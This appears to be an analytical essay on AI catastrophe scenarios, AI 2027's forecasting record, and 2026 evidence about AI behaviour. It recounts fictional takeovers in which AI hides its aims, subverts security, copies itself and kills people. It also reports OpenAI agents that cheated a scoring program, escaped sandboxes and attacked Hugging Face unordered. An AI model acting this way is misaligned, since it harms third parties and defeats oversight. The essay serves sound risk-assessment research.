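The best-known detailed scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025). *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's research on better algorithms 50% faster. In early 2027, AI systems can do nearly all of the company's programming, and China steals the best of them. Over the rest of that year, the systems improve themselves until they beat the best humans at every mental task, and they acquire goals that nobody intended. Staff find signs of these goals, and someone leaks a memo to the press. A committee of officials and company leaders then votes on whether to slow down.

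The text then splits into two endings. If the committee votes to keep racing, the AI systems build successors loyal to themselves and spread through business and government. American and Chinese AI systems negotiate what looks like a peace deal, but both are misaligned. By 2030 they run everything, and they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design, and its AI systems turn out to share human aims.

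Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed for "predictive accuracy", a stronger claim than most scenario writers make. But Lifland said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026) that this applied mainly to the large features, such as the rough date and the misalignment. The details had to be specific, so they were unlikely. He recalled giving only about a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems end up with.

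Choosing the most likely event at every point would not have helped, because it makes a scenario unrealistically calm. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always picks the more likely option would never include a strange event, even though the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%.

The argument depends mainly on three steps that come before the biological weapon: AI systems automate AI research within about a year, the company fails to correct the systems' goals, and rivalry with China keeps people from stopping. Lifland considers the deaths "overdetermined" once misaligned systems run the economy and the armies, so the weapon itself matters very little to the argument. The team also tried to write an ending in which humanity takes much longer to solve alignment, but couldn't make the politics believable. Such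 an ending may be politically implausible, or the five team members may have failed to imagine how it could happen.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, described his scenario *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) as a worst nightmare, not a prediction. In it, a company trains a system whose reasoning its staff can no longer read. The system hides its aims, subverts the company's security, copies itself elsewhere and sets the great powers against each other. War and an engineered organism kill most people. The story depends on very fast progress, faster than Clymer expected, and on nobody noticing the system's aims.

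Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes an illustrative story in which an AI model called Sable escapes from its developer, acquires money and human helpers, and spreads a disease that makes the world dependent on AI for treatment. Sable eventually becomes superintelligent and remakes the planet for its own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow this path because, as in the chess argument, they think only the ending is predictable. A year after publication, they could point to real AI agents that had escaped OpenAI's systems and hacked another company, though that matches only an early step in the story.

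Andrew Critch, who later co-wrote the taxonomy of omnicide, described a disaster without a villain in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies that let AI manage them outcompete those that don't, and trade more and more with each other. People enjoy the cheap goods. By the time people agree that the system no longer serves them, it is too well defended and too essential to their basic needs to switch off. Machines gradually use up the farmland, water and air that people need.

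Critch told this story in several versions, changing which kind of work AI takes over first and how quickly. The variation is part of his argument that competition leads to the same outcome in many ways. If companies or governments could reliably agree to hold back, all the versions would fail.

### How *AI 2027* has fared so far

Of the four, only *AI 2027* contains enough dated predictions to check. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, graded them in February in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and again in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). MIT Technology Review did its own check in December, which Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026) summarises.

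| Prediction | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | The best model scored 74.5% | AI Futures Project |
| Yearly revenue running at $18 billion for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion | AI Futures Project |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | A lead of 0 to 2 months | AI Futures Project |
| China is about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months, on one index | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
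| China starts to merge its AI research under the state in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
| The leading company is secure against top criminal hackers | Anthropic and OpenAI were not secure against current AI agents | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
| Revenue of $35 billion for the leading company in 2026 | Anthropic had nearly reached this by October | Newsroom America |
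| American shares rise 30% in 2026 | They did not | Newsroom America |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | No protest of that size | Newsroom America |

In February, AI Futures Project put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. Progress on the coding test was much slower: the best score was 72% when the forecast came out, and models gained 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. By August the overall figure was 70% to 90%, but some of that rise may come from leaving the old coding test out of the August grading. The February figure would also have been higher, at 75%, if each prediction had counted equally instead of each category.

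Then, in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. But METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and it relied heavily on evidence from Anthropic, much of which was redacted or came from staff estimates.

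Almost everyone else had erred in the other direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. A scenario that many reviewers had dismissed as too fast was therefore among the better predictions of what AI systems would be able to do.

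*AI 2027* poorly predicted how governments, markets and crowds would behave, and these predictions account for most of the misses in the table. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute likewise said that its predictions about the models had been good and those about society and the economy had been wrong, according to Newsroom America. Other critics never accepted that *AI 2027* was a forecast. The linguist Emily Bender called it "Big Tech fan fiction".

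### The trouble with the models behind it

The year in the title came partly from intuition and partly from mathematical models, and the models drew the most detailed criticism. One of them extrapolated METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon had been doubling every few months, and the model gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

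In June 2025 titotal, the blogger who tested Stockfish without its queen, published a long critique that concentrated on this assumption. If the first doubling takes T months, the time needed for all the doublings together, including the first, never passes a fixed limit:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + ... = 10T

If T is five months (an invented figure), the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. This is true whether today's systems can manage tasks of ten seconds or ten hours, so evidence about present abilities hardly affects the date. Titotal thought there was little justification for such a powerful assumption.

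The forecasters' partial answer is that a system that could do work of any length as well as a person would have no finite time horizon, so the curve has to bend upwards somewhere if such systems are possible. But it needn't bend at a steady 10%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the method has "huge weaknesses" and that disagreement about the curve leads to vastly different dates. AI Futures Project also admitted that a widely seen graph of the time horizon contained an error. Real progress was about 104% as fast as a correctly drawn curve and 66% as fast as the one in the graph.

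The replacement method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were that AI made programmers twice as fast and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months. He also estimated that a speed-up of 20 would mean AI could replace a company's programmers altogether. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19 to reach that point, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

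This is easier to check than an infinite time horizon, but it still depends on figures that nobody has measured well. Starting from a speed-up of 1.2, the upper end of what one METR study found, adds about a year. Using the growth rate implied by Anthropic's staff surveys, a doubling every three and a half months, takes off about half a year. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In an earlier METR trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

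The forecasts have moved back and forth. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing, and it was later by publication. By early 2026, his median for AI replacing a company's programmers was late 2029. In April he moved it to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the original timelines and favoured 2032, saw the others drift towards its date and then "snap back". After METR's November report, Lifland and colleagues all expected AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development.

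The original date may turn out to be right, but this supports the forecasters' models less than it seems to. Less than three months before METR's report, even their most aggressive model gave under a 4% chance of acceleration as large as they later inferred from the report. The model had underestimated acceleration, an error that favoured the story. In 2025, Lifland had set his forecast later than the original model's output to allow for unknown mistakes, and in August 2026 he was pleased to have done so. Three months later, the unknown mistakes seemed to be a reason for an earlier forecast instead.

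### Why a correct early chapter supports a late one only partly

A reader who watches the first part of *AI 2027* come true may well feel that the rest is on its way. Probability theory allows some of this. If a later event can happen only after the early chapter does, then:

P(later event, given the early chapter) = P(later event) / P(early chapter)

Suppose someone gave the events up to the end of 2026 a 25% chance of going roughly as described. If they did, the person gave the "race" ending a 40% chance, the "slowdown" ending 20% and something else 40%. At the start, the race ending therefore had a 10% chance and the slowdown ending 5%. Once the early events have happened as described, those chances rise to 40% and 20%. Both endings are four times as likely as before, but the race ending is still twice as likely as the slowdown ending. The two endings share everything up to the committee's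 vote, so an earlier event can change their relative likelihood only if it also bears on the vote or what follows.

When an early chapter comes true, it raises the probability of the later ones by less if it was easy to predict. If it had an 80% chance from the start, the later chances are multiplied by only 1.25. Kokotajlo and colleagues described their forecast through 2026 as "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because it mostly extended straight lines on graphs of computing power and test scores. From 2027 on, the story depends on AI speeding up its own development, which is much harder to extrapolate.

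It is also sensible to trust forecasters more after they have been right, but only about the kind of thing they were right about. Kokotajlo has a good record on the technology. In a 2021 scenario, written more than a year before ChatGPT, he foresaw models that reason step by step, export controls on chips and training runs costing $100 million. Collier (2026) reviewed that scenario in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". But the race ending depends on a committee's vote, China's response and people's willingness to hand over control, and *AI 2027* has done worst on how governments and the public behave.

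AI that can do AI research is also not necessarily superhuman at everything. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that METR's report covers only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later often accept that AI will automate this research, but think that progress elsewhere will have to wait for data that is slow to collect. METR's report should not change their minds about that delay. Even if superintelligence did arrive in 2027, its arrival would not show that it wanted anyone dead.

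### RAND looks for a scenario that works

The reverse approach is to start from extinction and work out what would cause it. RAND did this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the study behind Vermeer's article about three routes to extinction. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is *conclusively* an extinction threat, and tried to refute it. They examined whether nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate geoengineering could each kill every human, and what an AI system would have to do to bring each one about.

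Most of the attempts failed because there are so many people, spread so widely. Even a full nuclear exchange and the nuclear winter after it would probably leave survivors, and a disease that killed 99.99% of the population would leave about 800,000 people. Ordinary global warming would also leave habitable places. The researchers found it harder to dismiss the deliberate release of much stronger greenhouse gases, though this would take a huge industrial effort that others would probably notice. They couldn't show that AI would definitely cause extinction by any of these routes, but they couldn't rule it out either.

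They also identified four things an AI system would need to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. This list is probably the most useful part of the study, because governments can watch for these four things whichever weapon they fear.

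It also shows that the study has little bearing on the disagreement over *AI 2027*. By 2030 the AI systems in that story have all four. They run the factories, the robots and much of the government, and they wait to strike until they no longer need people. A sceptic who finds the biological weapon implausible has to return to an earlier part of the story and explain why humanity would never hand over that much control.

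Requiring a goal of extinction is too strict. In Critch's story nobody has such a goal, and Bostrom's paper clip maker kills people only as a side effect. The study also concerns literal extinction, so a world with 800,000 survivors who never rebuild would count as a failed scenario, although it would be an existential catastrophe. And because the study examined the three dangers separately, it doesn't show what a determined adversary could do with several at once.

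### "But how exactly?"

Some people who want more detail already take the danger seriously. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Timothy Dubber and the philosopher Seth Lazar complain that writers present loss of control in "comparatively vague and a priori terms". They argue that showing a catastrophe is conceivable gives people little idea what to do. They instead describe a specific scenario in which militaries build autonomous cyberwarfare systems that then attack power, water and other services, and no one can stop them.

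Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think that arguments about superintelligence move from capability to power without justification. A system may be brilliant at planning and still control nothing, and it would normally have to prove itself on smaller jobs before an organisation put it in charge of anything important. The paper clip story skips this stage. A believable account of how people come to hand over power might answer their objection, but a more ingenious weapon would not. *AI 2027* tries to give such an account, through systems that perform well, persuade their users and offer an advantage that no rival country dares refuse. Whether real institutions would give in so quickly depends on how people behave, and the scenario's forecasts about that have been weak.

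For a long time, hardly anyone tried to describe how an AI system would defeat humanity. In 2022, Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* found very little writing on this, but a great deal on why such a system might have bad goals. The chess argument may have been partly responsible, since there seems little point in studying the moves of an opponent who will always find a better one. Nintil thinks this is giving up too easily. Someone in the tenth century couldn't have foreseen air conditioning because the physics was unknown, but we know the relevant physics much better. We can also predict the outline of a takeover, in which the system would acquire resources, protect itself, work through people and eventually build robots.

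Nintil wrote short scenarios without advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or supernatural powers of persuasion, the three ingredients that readers most often reject as science fiction. The AI systems in these scenarios are still dangerous because they are fast, remember everything and plan well. But Nintil assumed they had a harmful goal, so the scenarios show at most that such a system could do terrible damage, and give no reason to think that one would try.

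Sceptics say these arguments tend to follow the same pattern. A sceptic asks how AI would kill everyone and gets an answer involving, say, microscopic robots. The sceptic explains why that is implausible, and the other person replies that this misses the point, because a superintelligent system would think of something else. The same thing happens with the next story, and after a few rounds the sceptic suspects that no objection could ever count against the claim.

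The physicist Michael Nielsen more openly discusses the objections to a scenario in which a doomsday cult uses AI to make a virus. He answers them one at a time: developers will train AI to refuse, such a virus may be impossible, the information is already public, and hardly anyone wants to end the world. He then gives what he considers the best objection, that humanity will respond with controls on laboratories, police work and AI of its own, as it usually has to new dangers. He says the scenario is meant to show how the arguments go, not to convince anyone.

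Nielsen also thinks that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. He is right that misuse doesn't require a rogue system. But someone who starts by arguing that AI would turn on its makers, and ends by arguing that a cult would misuse it, is now making a different claim, which needs its own evidence.

When a story is only an illustration and the objection concerns a replaceable part, such as the weapon in *AI 2027*, it is fair to reply that refuting the story doesn't refute the general claim. But the failure to correct the systems' goals is not a replaceable part. If a critic showed that developers could reliably find and fix unintended goals, Clymer's story, the story of Sable and the race ending of *AI 2027* would all fail, and anyone who was afraid because of them ought to become much less afraid. This would not refute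 Critch's story, because its machines may be doing just what their owners asked.

The reply is unfair when people count the successes of stories and ignore the failures. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%, would raise it to 25% after reading a scenario that withstood expert criticism, and expects half of all scenarios to do so. A scenario that collapses should then lower their estimate to 15%, because the average of the two possible results has to equal the estimate they started with:

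0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 15% = 20%

Someone who raises their estimate of the risk when a scenario holds up, but doesn't lower it when one fails, could become nearly certain of catastrophe just by reading enough scenarios, whether or not AI is dangerous. Leaving the estimate unchanged after a scenario is refuted is consistent only if a convincing scenario wouldn't have raised it. This standard is hard to keep because vivid detail readily raises people's estimates.

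Sceptics can make their own position just as hard to test. If they reject the general claim because it lacks detail, and reject every detailed scenario because so many details are unlikely to all come true, no argument could satisfy them. They can avoid this by naming the step they doubt and what would change their minds about it. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to doing so, since their view would be hard to defend if organisations started giving untested systems control over important decisions.

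Believers will find it hardest to test the idea that a misaligned system will behave well until it is strong enough to win. That would be a reasonable strategy for such a system, and Clymer's story and the race ending both depend on some version of it. But someone who treats bad behaviour as proof of misalignment, and good behaviour as proof that the system is hiding it, learns nothing from behaviour. If misbehaviour raises their estimate of the danger, good behaviour has to lower it at least a little, and by more when the system could not have detected that anyone was watching.

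## What the behaviour of existing AI systems shows about the pathways

During 2026, AI systems did several things that earlier writers had described only in stories, and did poorly at others that people had feared. Each observation covers one or two steps of a pathway. How much it should change an estimate of the risk depends on which scenarios need those steps and how much would still have to go wrong afterwards.

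### An attack nobody ordered

In July 2026, many OpenAI agents were working on a hacking test, each in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). They set up an unauthorised message board, used it to help each other cheat, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mostly covers the week of July 7 to 13. About 1,200 agents used the board that week and about 700 joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators.

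Judging by the agents' written reasoning, the most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's scoring program worked in order to trick it. Agents wrongly believed that they would fail if the program detected their cheating. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for passwords and computing resources to share. This is a fairly pure case of misalignment, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack another company and no outsider directed them to. It also supports the idea that a mundane goal can make harmful intermediate goals useful, since some agents sought the stolen access as a means to something else.

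Other details are more reassuring. The agents worked hard to mislead the scoring program, but Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it, and another rejected a plan to trick humans. The test's design was partly responsible for the behaviour, because the agents were instructed to hack and the investigators estimated that 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to break into by the intended method. OpenAI deactivated the main model afterwards.

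The agents pursued an unintended goal, cooperated and escaped from the sandbox. A takeover would also need a goal that outlasts the test and a way to keep running after the developer tries to switch the system off. A high score would have met the agents' goal, and they ran on OpenAI's computers.

But the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and couldn't question the model responsible for about 95% of the activity. Their agreement with the company also ruled out assessing how well its safeguards had worked. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its systems after July 13. A single week from the middle of the episode is a poor guide to what the agents would have done if left alone.

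### Networks without defenders

Researchers can measure how well AI can break into computers without waiting for an incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with simulated networks called cyber ranges. Earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

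These simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones. AISI has pointed out that its ranges lack active defenders and that models aren't penalised for setting off alerts. A model can therefore succeed on these ranges without avoiding detection.

Results on real software and hardware were more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" ones and 39% of the "Hard" ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did better on "Hard" than on "Medium", so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. It solved none of the "Elite" challenges. Before releasing the model, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

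An intruder that gets into a network still has to stay there while people try to remove it, turn the access into lasting damage to power or water supplies, and prevent a recovery. The ranges don't test these steps. The same skill can also help defenders. *When AI Leaves the Lab* says the British government is exploring the use of such models to protect its systems.

A criminal gang, an army and a rogue AI system could all use the ability to break into networks, so the results also don't favour one kind of attacker.

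### Persuasion in a debate and in daily life

An AI system that can't seize something by force might persuade people to hand it over. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people changed strangers' views on British policy. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In text conversations, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

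The AI systems' advantage over the debaters came largely from writing faster and at greater length. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a $1,500 monthly payment had moved by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of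 error that included zero. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved a different group's support by 21 points.

The obvious explanation is that the subject rarely came up. Four in ten people in the secret-persuasion group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. But this explains only part of the gap. On a broader measure of opinion, the secret campaign had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, and it raised the share of people who heard the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing one by the other gives the effect on those who heard it:

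0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The open conversation had an effect of 0.36, about five times that of secret persuasion. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to be much less persuasive than a real argument. People in the secret-persuasion group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

This makes it less likely that a company or an AI system could quietly change the opinions of a whole population. It is less reassuring about a system that needs to persuade only one engineer or official who is already discussing a decision with it. AI did well in open conversations like that, though neither study tested whether it could talk a trained overseer into ignoring a clear duty. Velez and colleagues also changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model specifically to persuade. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close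 election.

### How far to move an estimate

Some of these observations bear on several pathways and some on only one. An invented example shows the difference. A forecaster starts by giving four mutually exclusive outcomes the probabilities in the first column of figures.

| Outcome | At the start | AI breaks into a protected network | Agents attack without orders | Secret persuasion barely works |
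|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from rogue AI | 4% | 7.3% | 13.6% | 13.8% |
| Catastrophe from misuse | 4% | 7.3% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Catastrophe from gradual loss of influence | 2% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| No catastrophe | 90% | 81.8% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| *Any catastrophe* | *10%* | *18.2%* | *23.7%* | *22.4%* |

Suppose a break-in by AI is twice as likely if the world is heading for any of the three catastrophes as it is if not, because all three need very capable AI. When the break-in happens, the forecaster doubles the first three figures and then scales all four so that they add up to 100%. The probability of the general claim rises from 10% to 18.2%, but rogue AI is still as likely as misuse, so the break-in is not evidence for rogue AI in particular.

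If an attack without orders is twice as likely under the rogue AI outcome as under any other, observing one makes rogue AI twice as likely as misuse. In the example, the persuasion result is half as likely under gradual loss of influence as under the other outcomes, so it lowers the total probability of catastrophe. It also slightly raises the probabilities of rogue AI and misuse, because the probability taken from one outcome has to go to the rest.

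The first doubling is the weak point, because AI would presumably learn to break into networks even in a world where everything turns out well. If the forecaster thinks a break-in is equally likely whether or not a catastrophe follows, seeing one shouldn't change the estimate.

### AI that speeds up AI research

People also differ in how much acceleration they had expected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's progress was about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, barely changed his view in response, because he had already expected something similar. METR's team had not expected this, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress that year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

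The finding is less firm than the headline figure suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls from about 2 to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

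Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help the researchers must be getting if METR is right. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and more computing power is the other. So to double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

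pace of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12. The two figures are close, but the calculation rests on a very simple formula and the staff's figure is an informal guess.

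If faster research produces better AI, and better AI speeds up research, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Nobody has observed this yet. METR measured an increase in research speed, but for the scenario to happen, that speed must keep rising even as ideas become harder to find, and the resulting system's aims must then conflict with ours.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Of the survival stories, the acceleration in AI R&D most weakens the technical plateau. It also gives people less time to prepare for every other pathway.

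### Disease and gradual loss of influence

Testers can let an AI system carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. They can't do the same with an engineered disease, so the evidence on engineered diseases covers much less of the pathway. AISI has studied more than 30 advanced systems, in fields including chemistry and biology. Tests of this kind can show whether a model knows enough to help someone plan an experiment. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work without being caught, and make something that spreads despite vaccines and quarantine. A high score on a biology test should therefore raise estimates of the risk of misuse by less than it would if knowledge were the only obstacle.

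People are already handing work to AI, which is a step towards gradual loss of human influence. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code. In a more worrying example, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had too little time to read everything, so they relied heavily on AI models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in a small share of the attack. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively, and the investigators had to correct the account.

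Voters, by contrast, do not yet seem close to letting AI choose their government. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 1 in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote. That is still a lot of people if chatbots have hundreds of millions of users.

The loss would become permanent at a later step, when people want to take the work back and can't. Google could presumably return to code written by people, though it would be very expensive. The evidence for this pathway would be stronger if a company or ministry tried to remove an AI system it no longer trusted and found that it could not operate without the system.

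### Whether the lists foresaw any of this

Mowshowitz's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) calls the Hugging Face attack "exactly what has been predicted", and adds that readers would have dismissed the same events as too obvious if someone had published them as fiction.

The incident fits "rogue AIs" in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues and "sudden loss of control" in Chin's, and Sotala had written about AI systems that act as a group. But some of these schemes have categories so broad that almost any incident would fit. The theory behind the lists deserves more credit than their length, because it correctly predicted that capable systems would pursue an ordinary goal by means their makers never wanted. The scale and the odd motive were harder to foresee. A fair count would also include fears that events in 2026 did little to support, such as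 secret mass persuasion by chatbots.

METR wants companies to record incidents like this systematically and to investigate the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers. It has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Such records can reveal a cause that several incidents share, as well as near misses that are on no one's list. The reviewers of WASH-1400 looked for near misses of this kind in the early history of nuclear reactors.

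Tests of existing AI systems are of limited use for estimating how likely a very rare disaster is. Suppose an AI agent completes 10,000 independent runs without a disaster. The chance of disaster could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 per run, because even at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. A company that runs the agent a million times a year could then expect up to 300 disasters.

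Even this calculation is too generous. It assumes that the runs are independent, but at Hugging Face hundreds of agents joined the same attack because they were talking to each other. It assumes, too, that next year's models will behave like this year's. The number of recorded incidents also depends on how hard companies look for them, so a careful company can appear more dangerous than a careless one.

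## Whether many scenarios weaken the case for priority

Better records of incidents may eventually narrow the estimates of risk, but governments have to decide now how much money, law and attention to give the subject. Some critics think the variety of scenarios is a reason to give it less. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, complains that when other philosophers dismiss the danger, it usually isn't clear whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. Evidence about AI can settle whether the risk is negligible, but whether to ignore it also depends on what else people could do with the same resources.

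### Five pathways at 1% each

Many pathways to catastrophe seem to require many precautions. A government that tries to screen DNA orders, protect power stations, test AI models and guard against coups on one budget may do each badly.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are five pathways, each with a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe: an engineered disease, an attack on power and water, a takeover by a rogue AI system, a seizure of power by a small group, and a gradual loss of human influence. If no two can happen together, the total risk is 5%. The government could either halve the risk of an engineered disease, to 0.5%, or cut all five risks by a tenth, to 0.9% each. Either way, the total falls by half a percentage point, to 4.5%.

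If the same 5% is divided among ten pathways at 0.5% each, halving one of them removes only 0.25 percentage points, while cutting all ten by a tenth still removes 0.5 points. So if the total stays the same, a longer list weakens the case for each narrow measure but not for general ones.

Cost can still make the narrow measure the better choice:

| Measure | Cut in total risk | Cost | Cost per 0.1 point |
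|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the risk of engineered disease | 0.5 points | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| The same, but it raises the risk of a seizure of power to 1.3% | 0.2 points | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Cut all five risks by a tenth | 0.5 points | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if it also cuts an unlisted sixth risk of 1% | 0.6 points | $50 billion | $8.3 billion |

If the measure against disease works as planned, it costs less than half as much for the same benefit. But it might work by restricting the strongest models to a few approved organisations, which would make it easier for one of them to seize power. If that risk rose by 0.3 points, the cost advantage would disappear, and if it rose by 0.5 points, the government would have spent $20 billion without lowering the total risk.

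General measures act on a cause that several scenarios share. Better security at AI companies, for example, makes it harder for a terrorist to steal a model and harder for a rogue model to copy itself to outside computers. It would also help against an unforeseen attack that required a stolen or escaped model. But it would do little about a gradual loss of influence, in which customers willingly hand over their work, so real measures are less general than the one in the table.

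It is also harder to tell whether general measures work than whether specific ones do. A laboratory can count the dangerous DNA orders it has refused, but there is no such count of the catastrophes that better security has prevented. This makes it difficult to check the claim that better security cuts every risk by a tenth.

### Precautions that work against each other

People disagree about what the common cause is, and their view of it affects which measures they favour. Nielsen, whose cult scenario involves no rogue system, thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligent AI would provide, because it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. That power would contribute to many pathways to catastrophe whether or not anyone lost control of the AI. Nielsen therefore questions whether alignment is the right goal, since a model that reliably does what its user wants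 is less likely to go rogue but more useful to a cult.

Measures against an AI takeover can also conflict with more ordinary aims. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) consider limits on publishing AI models and their training data. These limits make sense if the fear is an autonomous system spreading beyond human control, but they could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies dominate the market. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue that the greatest risks have historically come from the people who control a technology. If that holds for AI, leaving fewer people in control to reduce the risk of a takeover could increase the greater risk from those people.

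Some measures avoid this problem. Richards and colleagues expect general agreement that autonomous AI should be kept out of the nuclear chain of command. They also support research into detecting manipulation by AI systems, which would be useful now and might help against a takeover later.

Conflicts between measures are a good reason to choose them carefully, but not much of a reason to give the whole problem less attention. They are also a reason to keep a long list of scenarios, because a planner who has thought only about terrorists would see no drawback in giving a few companies sole access to the strongest models.

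### Making the case without a route

A government can't choose measures for a danger that nobody has defined. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, raises this objection with a standard formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the probability of the harmful event, exposure is the value of what it threatens, and vulnerability is how much damage the event would do. Benthall accepts that the exposure could be enormous, since it might include every human life until the sun burns out. But he thinks "AI" is too imprecise a name for a hazard, and he wonders what outcomes could be "similarly bad" to extinction.

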